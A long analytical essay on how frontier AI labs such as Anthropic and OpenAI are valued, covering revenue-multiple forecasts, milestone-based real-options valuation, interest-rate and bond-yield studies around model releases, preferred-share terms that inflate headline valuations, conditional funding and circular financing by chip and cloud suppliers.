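Stanciuc reports that analysts at Goldman Sachs expect more than that, forecasting $685 billion of revenue in 2030, $586 billion of it from businesses. They also expect Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on computing by then, and to have no positive free cash flow until 2030. Computing would take 58% of revenue, slightly more than Anthropic projected for the second quarter of 2026, so the case depends on growth rather than cheaper computing. Goldman was a lead bank on the listing and had an interest in selling the shares. At the other extreme, the research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic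 at as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of the listing price.

Wang reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that bankers working on the listing applied revenue multiples to a forecast two years ahead, which is further than usual. They looked for suitable multiples among companies such as Palantir, which traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and Cloudflare, at about 42 times. This method needs no separate assumption about margins because it takes one from the comparison companies, whose computing costs are nothing like a lab's. The result also depends heavily on the forecast. The May valuation was 14 times the $70 billion in 2028 revenue that Anthropic projected during its fundraising, but only 5 times the $190 billion to $200 billion projected by August.

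The formula can also calculate the return buyers would earn at a given price. Cape Fear Advisors did this in October for an expected listing at $2 trillion, assuming that after one more year Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, did in its best decade. If next year's revenue came to about $82 billion, buyers would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% available from US government bonds. If it came to $193 billion, they would earn between 11.4% and 13.9%. The lower revenue figure already looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic's run rate had almost reached it by the end of October. Buyers also paid about a quarter less than $2 trillion, which adds roughly three percentage points a year to each of these returns.

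### Valuing one milestone at a time

A single forecast for 2030 doesn't show the points at which a company might fail or its investors might stop funding it. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (Kurz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "real-options" framework that values those points separately. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later investment, such as paying for the next stage of a project only if the previous one worked.

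The valuation starts with the discounted cash flow of the existing business. For each milestone the company might reach, it adds the milestone's probability times its value, discounted to today. It then subtracts the money already committed. A milestone's value is the value of the existing business at that point, plus the extra operating income, plus the further opportunities that open up only once the company gets there, minus the costs of regulation and of carrying out the work.

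Kurz and colleagues applied this to a Swiss start-up that makes AI software for energy traders. The amounts are in millions of Swiss francs.

| Milestone | Years away | Probability | Value if reached | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable system, two trial customers | 0.25 | 82% | 13.9 | 15% | 11.0 |
| Two paying trial customers | 0.5 | 67% | 34.9 | 20% | 21.4 |
| First recurring revenue | 1 | 52% | 79.3 | 25% | 33.0 |
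| Ten or more customers | 2 | 38% | 198.5 | 30% | 44.6 |

The milestones add up to 110 million francs. Subtracting 15 million of committed investment and adding 5 million for the existing business gives exactly 100 million, the valuation the start-up was asking for. So the table is better evidence of what someone would have to believe to pay that price than of what the company is worth. Kurz and colleagues call it a demonstration and not a validation. The table may also count some value twice, because the opportunities opened by an early milestone include the later milestones, which have their own rows.

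The method is most useful for locating disagreements. If the chance of reaching ten customers falls by ten percentage points, the start-up's value falls by 11.7 million francs, more than it would for the same change at any other milestone. Two investors who disagree about a frontier lab could likewise find out whether they differ on, say, when it will automate its own research or what customers would pay for the result. Kurz and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to probability estimates from people with a stake in the company. They expect most of the value of companies that build their own models to lie in later opportunities, which are the hardest to estimate. For labs without a product, like Safe Superintelligence, those opportunities make up nearly the whole valuation.

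### Why a price is not a capability forecast

It's tempting to read a trillion-dollar valuation as a prediction that AI will become extremely capable. The trouble is that very different futures would justify the same price. Here are three invented ones, each of which gives a lab $100 billion of profit and, at 18 times profit, a value of $1.8 trillion:

| Future | Revenue of all AI companies | Lab's share | Lab's margin | Lab's profit |
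|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely capable AI, many rivals | $4 trillion | 20% | 12.5% | $100 billion |
| Very useful AI, two strong labs | $800 billion | 50% | 25% | $100 billion |
| Moderately useful AI, cheap computing | $500 billion | 50% | 40% | $100 billion |

Inferring investors' expectations from a lab's valuation is what economists call an identification problem, because different combinations of causes could produce the same price. The price depends on AI capability, market share, margins, computing costs, regulation and the discount rate. Some of these could push it either way. A strict licensing law might reduce a lab's revenue by delaying its models, or increase it by keeping out smaller rivals. Better AI can also lower a company's price, as when Nvidia's shares fell after DeepSeek's R1 showed that a cheap model could match an expensive one.

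The most extreme futures also add almost nothing to the price. Profits are worthless to shareholders if AI kills everyone, and of little use if AI makes everything so abundant that money hardly matters. An investor who takes either possibility seriously would therefore pay only for the remaining scenarios. An investor who came to believe that AI was advancing much faster, but that the extra speed led mostly to disaster, should offer less for a lab's shares. A lab's price could also stay the same while investors became both more hopeful about its revenue and more afraid of its technology.

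For these reasons, economists who want to know what investors expect from AI have turned to government bonds. A bond pays a fixed sum, so its price depends mainly on how much investors value having money at a later date, not on which lab wins or how much computing costs.

### What interest rates suggest

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), considers two cases, aligned transformative AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and unaligned AI that causes human extinction.

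Both prospects give people less reason to save. Those who expect to be far richer in ten years have little need to put money aside now, and those who expect to be dead have none. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates. The simplest version of this idea is the Ramsey rule:

Real interest rate = impatience + (growth in consumption × how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer)

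With textbook values of 1% for impatience and 1 for how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, growth of 2% a year corresponds to a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% corresponds to a rate of 31%. A yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

The rule also shows why share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If the loss of appeal is greater than 1, the interest rate rises more than growth does, and shares can lose value in a booming economy. Extinction risk lowers share prices and raises interest rates, so only interest rates move in the same direction in both futures that Chow and colleagues consider.

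Earlier studies had found little connection between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues thought this was because economists had measured real rates badly, by estimating expected inflation from past data. They instead used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. But they found a similar link when they looked at changes in growth forecasts, and at bursts of valuable patents that gave investors a reason to expect growth.

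The essay concluded from the low rates on 30- to 50-year bonds in 2023 that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He thought central banks' fight against inflation had probably caused the increase, with some contribution from technology companies borrowing to build data centres. In his view, the rate is evidence against 30% growth any time soon, but is of little use for telling whether growth will be 5% or the usual 2% or 3%.

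The test is weaker still for events that are uncertain and far away. Suppose a bond would normally yield 1%, and investors come to think there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless to them by the time it matures. They would then pay half as much for it. If the bond matures in 10 years, its yield rises to about 8%, an obvious increase. If it matures in 30 years, its yield rises only to 3.4%. A 30-year rate of 2.75% therefore doesn't rule out a substantial fear or hope of transformative AI some decades from now.

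Low interest rates are also compatible with trillion-dollar labs. Even Goldman's $685 billion would be well under 1% of the world economy. Halperin thinks AI companies could plausibly make a great deal of money in something like the late-1990s dot-com boom, without economic growth coming anywhere near 30%.

Other objections concern the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If people get more of what they already have, extra money quickly becomes less useful to them, but if AI creates new products they badly want, such as cures for ageing, money could stay just as useful and saving just as sensible. The extinction argument is also open to doubt. Someone who spends everything because they expect the world to end is ruined if it doesn't, so even a pessimist may prefer to save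 in case it survives.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, predicts an even larger effect than Chow and colleagues do. The model assumes that AI will move income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and that people who are wealthy when it arrives will control more of them. Everyone would then compete to build wealth beforehand. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Actual rates have been far below that, so either investors don't expect such a future soon or they don't behave as the model assumes.

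### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on so many things that AI's contribution is hard to isolate. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how US government bond yields changed around the release of new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

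Yields fell, at some maturities by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often such a drop would occur by chance. In one test, they picked random dates within each year and repeated the analysis, 5,000 times in all. In another, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond data forwards or backwards in time. They also split the releases by whether users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, then predicted that general AI would arrive sooner or later than they had before. The predicted date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. The table shows p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value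 is the chance of a movement at least this large if releases had no effect.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | shifted data | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Predicted date moved closer | random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Predicted date moved closer | shifted data | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Predicted date moved away | random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

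The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that forecasters saw as good news about progress, but weak for the longer period. The decline after good news remained when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three releases, though some omissions made it statistically insignificant. It also remained at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. However, 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, when a new model appeared about every three weeks, so the periods overlap heavily. The method for separating them works properly only if every release has the same effect.

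The fall in interest rates is puzzling because, if Chow and colleagues are right, good news about AI should raise them. In the 2025 version, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi suggested that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or had come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. The 2026 version calculates the size of the changes required. Each release would have cut expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid progress made investors so much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi now give more space to other explanations.

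Several economists have suggested how good news about AI could lower yields. In a 2026 paper, Maresca, who had earlier predicted much higher rates, argues that AI may enrich people who own shares while threatening the wages of those who hold safe bonds. Bondholders would then save more, even as the economy grew faster. Caballero expects the gains to go mostly to the wealthy, who save a larger part of their income and need assets to invest it in.

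In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron look to the government's finances instead. Faster economic growth raises tax revenue much more than spending, which makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. In their data, yields fell by 0.09 points in the fifteen days around a release, which by their estimate would take only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release. That is a far more believable change than the one in the growth-pessimism account. They warn that Congress could cancel the benefit by cutting taxes, as it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

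Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against a US government default. The price should have fallen if investors had come to see the debt as safer, but it showed no clear pattern around the releases. They don't think their data can settle which explanation is right.

The results may also depend on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With these models included, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Andrews and Farboodi say their results barely change when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which released open-weight models, so the two studies differ on how much the choice of models matters.

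Andrews and Farboodi also checked the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the labs, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Neither moved much differently from usual around the releases, whether the news about progress was good or bad. Shareholders may have expected most of the models, or the effects of higher expected profits and a change in the discount rate may have offset each other.

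## How share terms and conditional money raise the headline figure

Even well-informed investors would usually value the whole company below its headline valuation, though the calculations so far have treated the two as equal. The headline figure applies the price of the newest shares to every share in the company, even though many older shares lack the rights that the newest ones carry. Some headline valuations also count money that an investor has promised but not yet paid.

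### Why the newest shares are worth more

Suppose an investor pays $100 billion for 10% of a lab, which gives the lab a headline valuation of $1 trillion. The shares carry a liquidation preference, so if another company buys the lab, the investor can take either 10% of the sale price or the first $100 billion of it. Suppose also that the lab will sell for $2 trillion, $1 trillion or $300 billion, with equal probability.

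| Sale price | Investor receives | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| $300 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Average: $1.1 trillion | $133 billion | $967 billion |

If every share were worth as much as each of the investor's, the company would be worth ten times $133 billion, or $1.33 trillion. It is worth $1.1 trillion on average, so the headline method overstates its value by 21%. The whole difference comes from the $300 billion sale, in which the investor owns a tenth of the shares but receives a third of the money.

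The investor pays $100 billion for a stake worth $133 billion on average because the sale is some years away and investors want a return for waiting. If the same discount applies to the whole company, it is worth $825 billion today, so the $1 trillion headline figure is still 21% too high.

### What the contracts of 135 start-ups showed

Gornall and Strebulaev did the same calculation for 135 highly valued American start-ups, using real contracts. They took each company's share terms from its certificate of incorporation, a legal document that sets out what each class of share is entitled to. The average company had eight classes.

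They then assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price, and looked for the company value at which the new shares would be worth exactly that price. For each trial value, their model covers every price and date at which the company might later be sold or listed. In each case it calculates which shareholders would convert to common shares, what the others would be paid in order of rank, and how the remainder would be divided.

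In the published version, Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and that 14 companies' valuations were more than double it. The 2017 draft, with an average of 50%, gave a range from 5% to 250%. Common shares, which have none of the protections, were overvalued by 56%, and Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion once they corrected for the terms. (Kurz and colleagues cite the 48% as the gap for common shares, but it is the gap for the whole company.)

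The draft compares the terms using an invented start-up that has already raised $50 million and now raises $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. Each row below changes one term for the newest investors.

| What the newest investors get | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| Their money back in a sale, ranking equally with earlier investors | 30% |
| The same, but ahead of all other investors | 36% |
| 1.25 times their money back | 42% |
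| Their money back plus a share of the rest | 53% |
| A right to refuse conversion if the company lists below the price they paid | 55% |
| Their money back even in a listing | 56% |
| A 25% gain even in a listing | 75% |
| Twice their money back in a sale | 94% |

The most generous terms have the largest effect on the headline figure, but few investors get them. Among the actual companies, 30% had put their newest investors ahead of everyone else, 24% had given them a veto over a low-priced listing, and 15% had guaranteed them a return in a listing through a ratchet, which gives investors extra shares if the listing price is too low.

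In October 2014 the payments company Square raised $150 million at $15.46 a share, for a headline valuation of $6 billion. It had promised the new investors at least $18.56 a share if it listed, a term known as a ratchet. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company was worth $2.2 billion. A year later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money. The October investors received another $93 million of shares, at the expense of the other shareholders.

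Generous terms can make a falling valuation look like a rising one. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches and during a financial crisis. It promised investors twice their money back, and its headline valuation rose by 36%. In Gornall and Strebulaev's model, its fair value fell by 67%. They don't accuse the company of manipulation, since it may have had no easier way to raise money.

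"Fair value" here means the company value that fits the price of the newest shares, so if the buyers overpaid, it is too high too. The model also assumes that investors and companies priced every term correctly. Tax appraisers, who value common shares separately so that companies can set the price of staff options, find a far larger gap. One provider put the typical overvaluation of common shares at about 186% for companies at their third main funding round, compared with a median of 37% in the 2017 draft. But appraisers have a reason to choose low values, because these reduce tax.

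### How much of this applies to frontier labs

A headline valuation can be distorted even when the sums a lab might have to repay are small beside its value. The invented start-up had raised only 15% of its valuation, and its headline was 30% too high. Anthropic had raised a similar share when it filed its prospectus. By Mowshowitz's count the total was $141 billion, about 15% of its May valuation.

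A smaller investment makes the overstatement worse. When the start-up raised only $10 million at the same valuation, the overstatement rose to 44%, and when it raised $400 million, it fell to 14%. An investor who is owed a small amount will probably get all of it back even if the company sells for very little, so the protection is worth more per dollar invested. The headline method then applies the price of those well-protected shares to the company's other shares, which are mostly unprotected.

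The preference is less valuable if the company is unlikely to sell for less than the headline valuation. If the worst case in the $1 trillion example were a sale at $900 billion instead of $300 billion, the overstatement would be under 3%. The same applies to older preferred shares. Someone who invested in Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 was entitled to so little per share that the preference hardly mattered a year later.

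A stock market listing has a bigger effect, because preferred shares normally convert to common shares when a company lists. Suppose the lab in the example has an 80% chance of listing before anyone can buy it, and could be worth the same three amounts by then. The investor's preference would matter in only 20% of cases, and the overstatement would drop from 21% to about 4%. A ratchet that guaranteed the investor's money back in a listing would restore the full 21%.

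Anthropic's May 2026 investors also had little time in which a preference could have helped them, because the company announced its draft prospectus the following month and listed in November. If their shares carried only the one-times preference that Forge lists, the $965 billion valuation was probably a few percent too high. This problem disappeared after the listing. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two main classes of share, A and N, have identical rights except for voting and conversion, so one price can apply to both.

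OpenAI is still private, and its listing may be some way off, so any protections in its November 2026 shares could last longer. They might also partly explain why OpenAI was valued at 25 times revenue that month and Anthropic at 18. If OpenAI's headline valuation were 30% too high, like the invented start-up's, the company would be worth about $960 billion, or 19 times revenue. This shows that private investors could pay a much higher multiple without being much more optimistic, but the 30% is not an estimate for OpenAI, which is far larger than the start-up and has different prospects.

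A smaller distortion comes from counting options that a company has set aside for future staff but not yet granted. Gornall and Strebulaev object that a company can't make itself more valuable by authorising shares it hasn't issued. In their hypothetical start-up, unissued options make up 5% of all shares, and leaving them out cuts the overstatement from 30% to 23%.

### Money promised and money paid

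Four recent commitments to OpenAI and Anthropic totaled $155 billion, of which the investors paid or planned to pay $40 billion upfront.

| Commitment | Total | First payment | What the rest depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank to OpenAI, March 2025 | up to $40 billion, a quarter of it from other investors | $10 billion | OpenAI's corporate restructuring, for half of the total |
| Amazon to OpenAI, February 2026 | $50 billion | $15 billion | conditions that reportedly included a stock market listing |
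| Amazon to Anthropic, April 2026 | up to $25 billion | $5 billion | milestones for computing capacity |
| Google to Anthropic, April 2026 | up to $40 billion | $10 billion | performance targets, including revenue |

If some of the promised money counted in a post-money valuation never arrives, the valuation is too high by that amount, though the share price stays the same. OpenAI's $300 billion valuation of March 2025 counted all $40 billion of the SoftBank deal. If OpenAI had failed to restructure by the end of the year, SoftBank could have cut the deal to $20 billion, and the valuation would have been $280 billion. Similarly, the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 would be $817 billion without Amazon's last $35 billion.

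Unpaid money changes these valuations by only 4% to 7%. It matters much more for estimating how long a lab can keep paying its bills. On the day of the SoftBank announcement, OpenAI could count on $20 billion, half the headline amount.

When funding depends on revenue targets, a lab that misses them doesn't get the money even though it needs cash, while one that meets them could usually have raised money elsewhere. Such funding therefore gives shareholders little protection against the outcomes that worry them most. If the funding depends on computing capacity instead, a lab could meet the conditions even with poor sales.

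Google's commitment to Anthropic is the best-documented example of conditional funding. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported on 24 April that Google would pay $10 billion in cash immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets. The contracts became public with Anthropic's prospectus in October, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets, the capacity targets for Amazon's money and several of the prices at which notes convert to shares. US rules let companies withhold details they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. Outsiders can see that the money is conditional, but they can't judge how likely Anthropic is to get it.

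In its report for the second quarter of 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), disclosed a $20 billion commitment to a private company, payable in tranches through 2030 if the company reaches "operational and financial milestones". Alphabet can provide the money as notes or as shares. The report doesn't name the company, but the terms fit Anthropic. The amount is $10 billion less than in April, perhaps because Anthropic had already met a target or the two companies had settled part of the commitment in another way.

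EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported that Google later had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the listing price. Anything Google spent on them would reduce its remaining commitment by the same amount, so adding the $10 billion option to the $40 billion from April would count some of the money twice.

Some commitments never involve cash. The chip supplier Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for equipment. Rijo quotes a clause under which "in no event" will the notes pay out cash to Anthropic. The notes give Anthropic more computing power, but it can't use them to pay staff or other suppliers.

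### Why Google paid less than half the May price

Google's first $10 billion bought Anthropic shares at a valuation of $350 billion. That was the company's pre-money valuation in February, and Amazon invested $5 billion at the same valuation in the same week as Google, according to Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more* (2026). About a month later, other investors bought shares at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion.

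Share prices give a better comparison because the number of shares changed between February and May. Forge lists a class of Anthropic preferred stock at $259.14 a share, which fits the February valuation. If Google paid that price, its $10 billion bought about 38.6 million shares, which would have been worth $22.7 billion at May's price of $589.01.

Different share rights can't explain a gap this large. The May price was 127% higher, whereas in Gornall and Strebulaev's hypothetical start-up, even a promise of twice the investors' money back produced an overstatement of only 94%. Strategic investors mostly hold non-voting shares, which might justify a discount, but hardly one of more than half.

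Anthropic's revenue better explains the high price in May. Its run rate more than tripled between the February and May rounds, so the May investors were buying into a much larger business. But Anthropic's executives must have known in April that sales were growing extremely fast, so they had little reason to accept February's price from a new buyer who offered nothing else.

Bloomberg reported that Google would also support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, which the lab badly needed. Anthropic may have accepted a low share price partly in exchange for that capacity, some of which Google would also charge for as cloud spending. Amazon, which paid the same share price, told Fortune (2026) that its investment in Anthropic was separate from their commercial relationship. But under the contracts, Amazon's further funding depends partly on computing capacity, which makes the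 two look less separate.

Another possibility is that the companies had agreed on the price well before April. Two investors paid exactly the February valuation in the same week, which suggests that neither had negotiated a new one. GIC's (2026) statement announcing Anthropic's May round described $15 billion from large cloud companies as "previously committed". Amazon supplied $5 billion of it, and the remaining $10 billion matches Google's first payment. The statement shows that the commitments came before the May round, but not when the companies first agreed on the price.

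SoftBank's investment in OpenAI shows how a payment can reflect a valuation agreed months earlier. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest at a $300 billion valuation. In October, other investors bought shares from OpenAI's staff at a $500 billion valuation, but SoftBank still paid the March price when it made its last payment of $22.5 billion in December. It got the lower price because it had taken the risk earlier.

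Google's bargain may reflect both an early agreement and a discount for computing capacity, but the public contracts don't separate the two. The bargain seems to have been limited to the first payment. At the end of June, Alphabet recorded its $20 billion commitment as a liability worth $457 million. If the commitment had let Google buy Anthropic shares at February's price, it would have been a valuable asset, since $20 billion would have bought shares worth about $45 billion at the May price. The later payments are therefore probably at prices much closer to the market's, as Google's option to buy at the listing price was. This inference relies on Alphabet's own estimate and assumes that the unnamed company is Anthropic.

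The April valuation was well below what Anthropic was worth by then. The May valuation was much closer to those implied by secondary-market trades in July and by the listing in November, when the shares no longer carried a preference. Someone who read only the Google announcement would have valued Anthropic at well under half as much as OpenAI, a month before Anthropic overtook it.

Averaging the different prices doesn't solve the problem. The average price in Anthropic's May round, including the cheap shares that probably came from convertible notes, was about $246, which implies a valuation of about $400 billion. But the note holders had probably agreed on their prices one or two years earlier, so the average mixes investors' views of the company in May 2026 with views from two earlier points, when it was much smaller and riskier.

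## When the investor is also the supplier

If Google got its Anthropic shares cheaply in return for computing capacity, the share price partly reflected the terms of the computing deal. Many of the largest investments in frontier labs have this problem, because the investor also sells chips or cloud services to the lab, and some of the money it invests comes back as revenue. Critics call this circular financing. They worry that it exaggerates demand for AI and lets companies that profit from a lab's spending help set the lab's valuation.

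### Following $10 billion around the loop

Suppose a chip company pays $10 billion for 2% of a lab, which gives the lab a headline valuation of $500 billion. The lab spends the entire $10 billion on the company's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make.

| Step | Chip company's cash | Lab's cash |
|---|---|---|
| The chip company buys 2% of the lab | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| The lab buys chips | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |
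| The chip company makes the chips | −$2.5 billion | no change |
| Total | −$2.5 billion | no change |

In effect, the two companies have traded chips for shares. The chip company has less cash than before, but its accounts show $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit because buying shares counts as an investment, not a cost. If the lab earns more than $10 billion by selling what the chips produce, outside customers will have paid for the chips and the arrangement will have done no harm. Otherwise, the chip company will have exchanged its chips for shares that may be worth very little.

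The news of a deal can raise both companies' values before any money moves. In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares rose 4%, adding roughly $170 billion to the company's value, well above the most it had offered to invest. By December the companies still had no final contract, and Nvidia had warned in a quarterly filing that there was "no assurance that any investment will be completed".

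### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so the record of its deals comes from its suppliers' filings and company announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the purchase contracts. Its figures imply that OpenAI's contracts with Amazon are worth about $138 billion, which is Amazon's total for the two labs minus Anthropic's part.

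| Supplier | What it promised OpenAI | What it has paid | What OpenAI agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13 billion | $11.6 billion by September 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
| Nvidia | up to $100 billion, later $30 billion | reportedly a $30 billion stake | 10 gigawatts of systems, in the letter of intent |
| AMD | rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares | depends on chips installed and AMD's share price | 6 gigawatts of chips |
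| Oracle | no share purchase | – | about $300 billion of cloud services |
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion at first | about $138 billion of cloud services |

In October 2025, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, reversed the usual arrangement, in which the supplier buys shares in the customer. It gave OpenAI warrants to buy AMD shares for one cent each, which amounts to a discount on the chips. AMD's shares rose by almost a quarter that day, adding more to its market value than the discount cost. Oracle's contract isn't circular, since Oracle didn't buy OpenAI shares as part of it, but it also depends on OpenAI being able to pay.

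Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI has run the longest. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from OpenAI's leaked accounts that close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs went to Microsoft, which was more than OpenAI's revenue that year. OpenAI therefore needed investors' money to pay Microsoft, one of its largest investors.

Nvidia has since cut back two of its plans with OpenAI. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that the companies had dropped the plan and that Nvidia would instead buy $30 billion of shares in OpenAI's next round. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) argued that the smaller deal was still circular, because OpenAI was about to become an early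 customer for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Under the other plan, Nvidia would act as guarantor for a huge data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI wants to lease from SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted to rely on Nvidia's. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would cover some of the lease and power payments and part of any fall in the value of the buildings and equipment. In return, it would be the only chip supplier for the campus's first phase. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell by around 5%. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that the guarantee Nvidia signed in August was for no more than $105 billion.

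Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, attributes the cut to the fall in the share price, since nothing about the campus had changed. If so, shareholders don't automatically reward a supplier for financing its customers. The comparison with September 2025 is inexact because a shareholder profits if the lab does well, while a guarantor can only lose money on the guarantee and needs enough chip sales to make up for any loss.

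### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus gives a much fuller account. In the table, "further money" means amounts that suppliers have promised on conditions such as revenue or the delivery of computing capacity.

| Supplier | Money paid | Further money | What Anthropic agreed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20 billion in 2026, plus earlier investments | up to $10 billion | at least $121.3 billion by 2033 |
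| Amazon | $13 billion | up to $15 billion | at least $110 billion by 2036 |
| Microsoft | part of a promised $5 billion, and $1 billion in November 2026 | not disclosed | at least $44.9 billion by 2033 |
| Nvidia | part of a promised $10 billion, and $10 billion in November 2026 | not disclosed | buys its chips' capacity through other companies |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | up to $42 billion of notes, for rent only | about $125 billion of rent over five years |
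| AMD | $2.5 billion | up to $2.5 billion | chips, under a supply agreement of July 2026 |

In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia together promised to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic thus committed to spend twice as much with Microsoft as the two companies might invest at most.

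Amazon has described its investment in Anthropic as separate from their commercial relationship, but the terms of its loans connect the two. Before the November listing, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that it had made to Anthropic in earlier years. According to Cape Fear Advisors' figures, about a sixth of them converted into shares at the listing, and the rest will either convert later or fall due. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found that Amazon can choose to collect any loans that fall due by paying Anthropic less for what it buys.

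The same suppliers took part in Anthropic's stock market listing. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic closed a $26.0 billion private placement, a sale of shares to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, AMD bought $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron each bought $1 billion. An investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. Micron and TSMC supply the industry, but neither is known to sell directly to Anthropic.

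All seven investors paid the public offering price of $83 a share. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they had committed fixed dollar amounts before the price was set, so they couldn't bargain over it. But their money made up 22% of the $119.5 billion raised in the placement and public offering combined, and Anthropic might have had to accept a lower price if it had sold that much more stock to the public.

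Less of the money was new than it seemed. Zinner (2026) calculated in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of it, and their purchases reduced what Anthropic could later ask them for by the same amount. Cape Fear Advisors also links Nvidia's $10 billion to the investment it promised in 2025. But as AllMind notes, Anthropic's February round already included part of that investment, so some of what Nvidia paid in November was probably new.

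### What the $895 billion includes

In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The payments stretch over the next two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The total equals about 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

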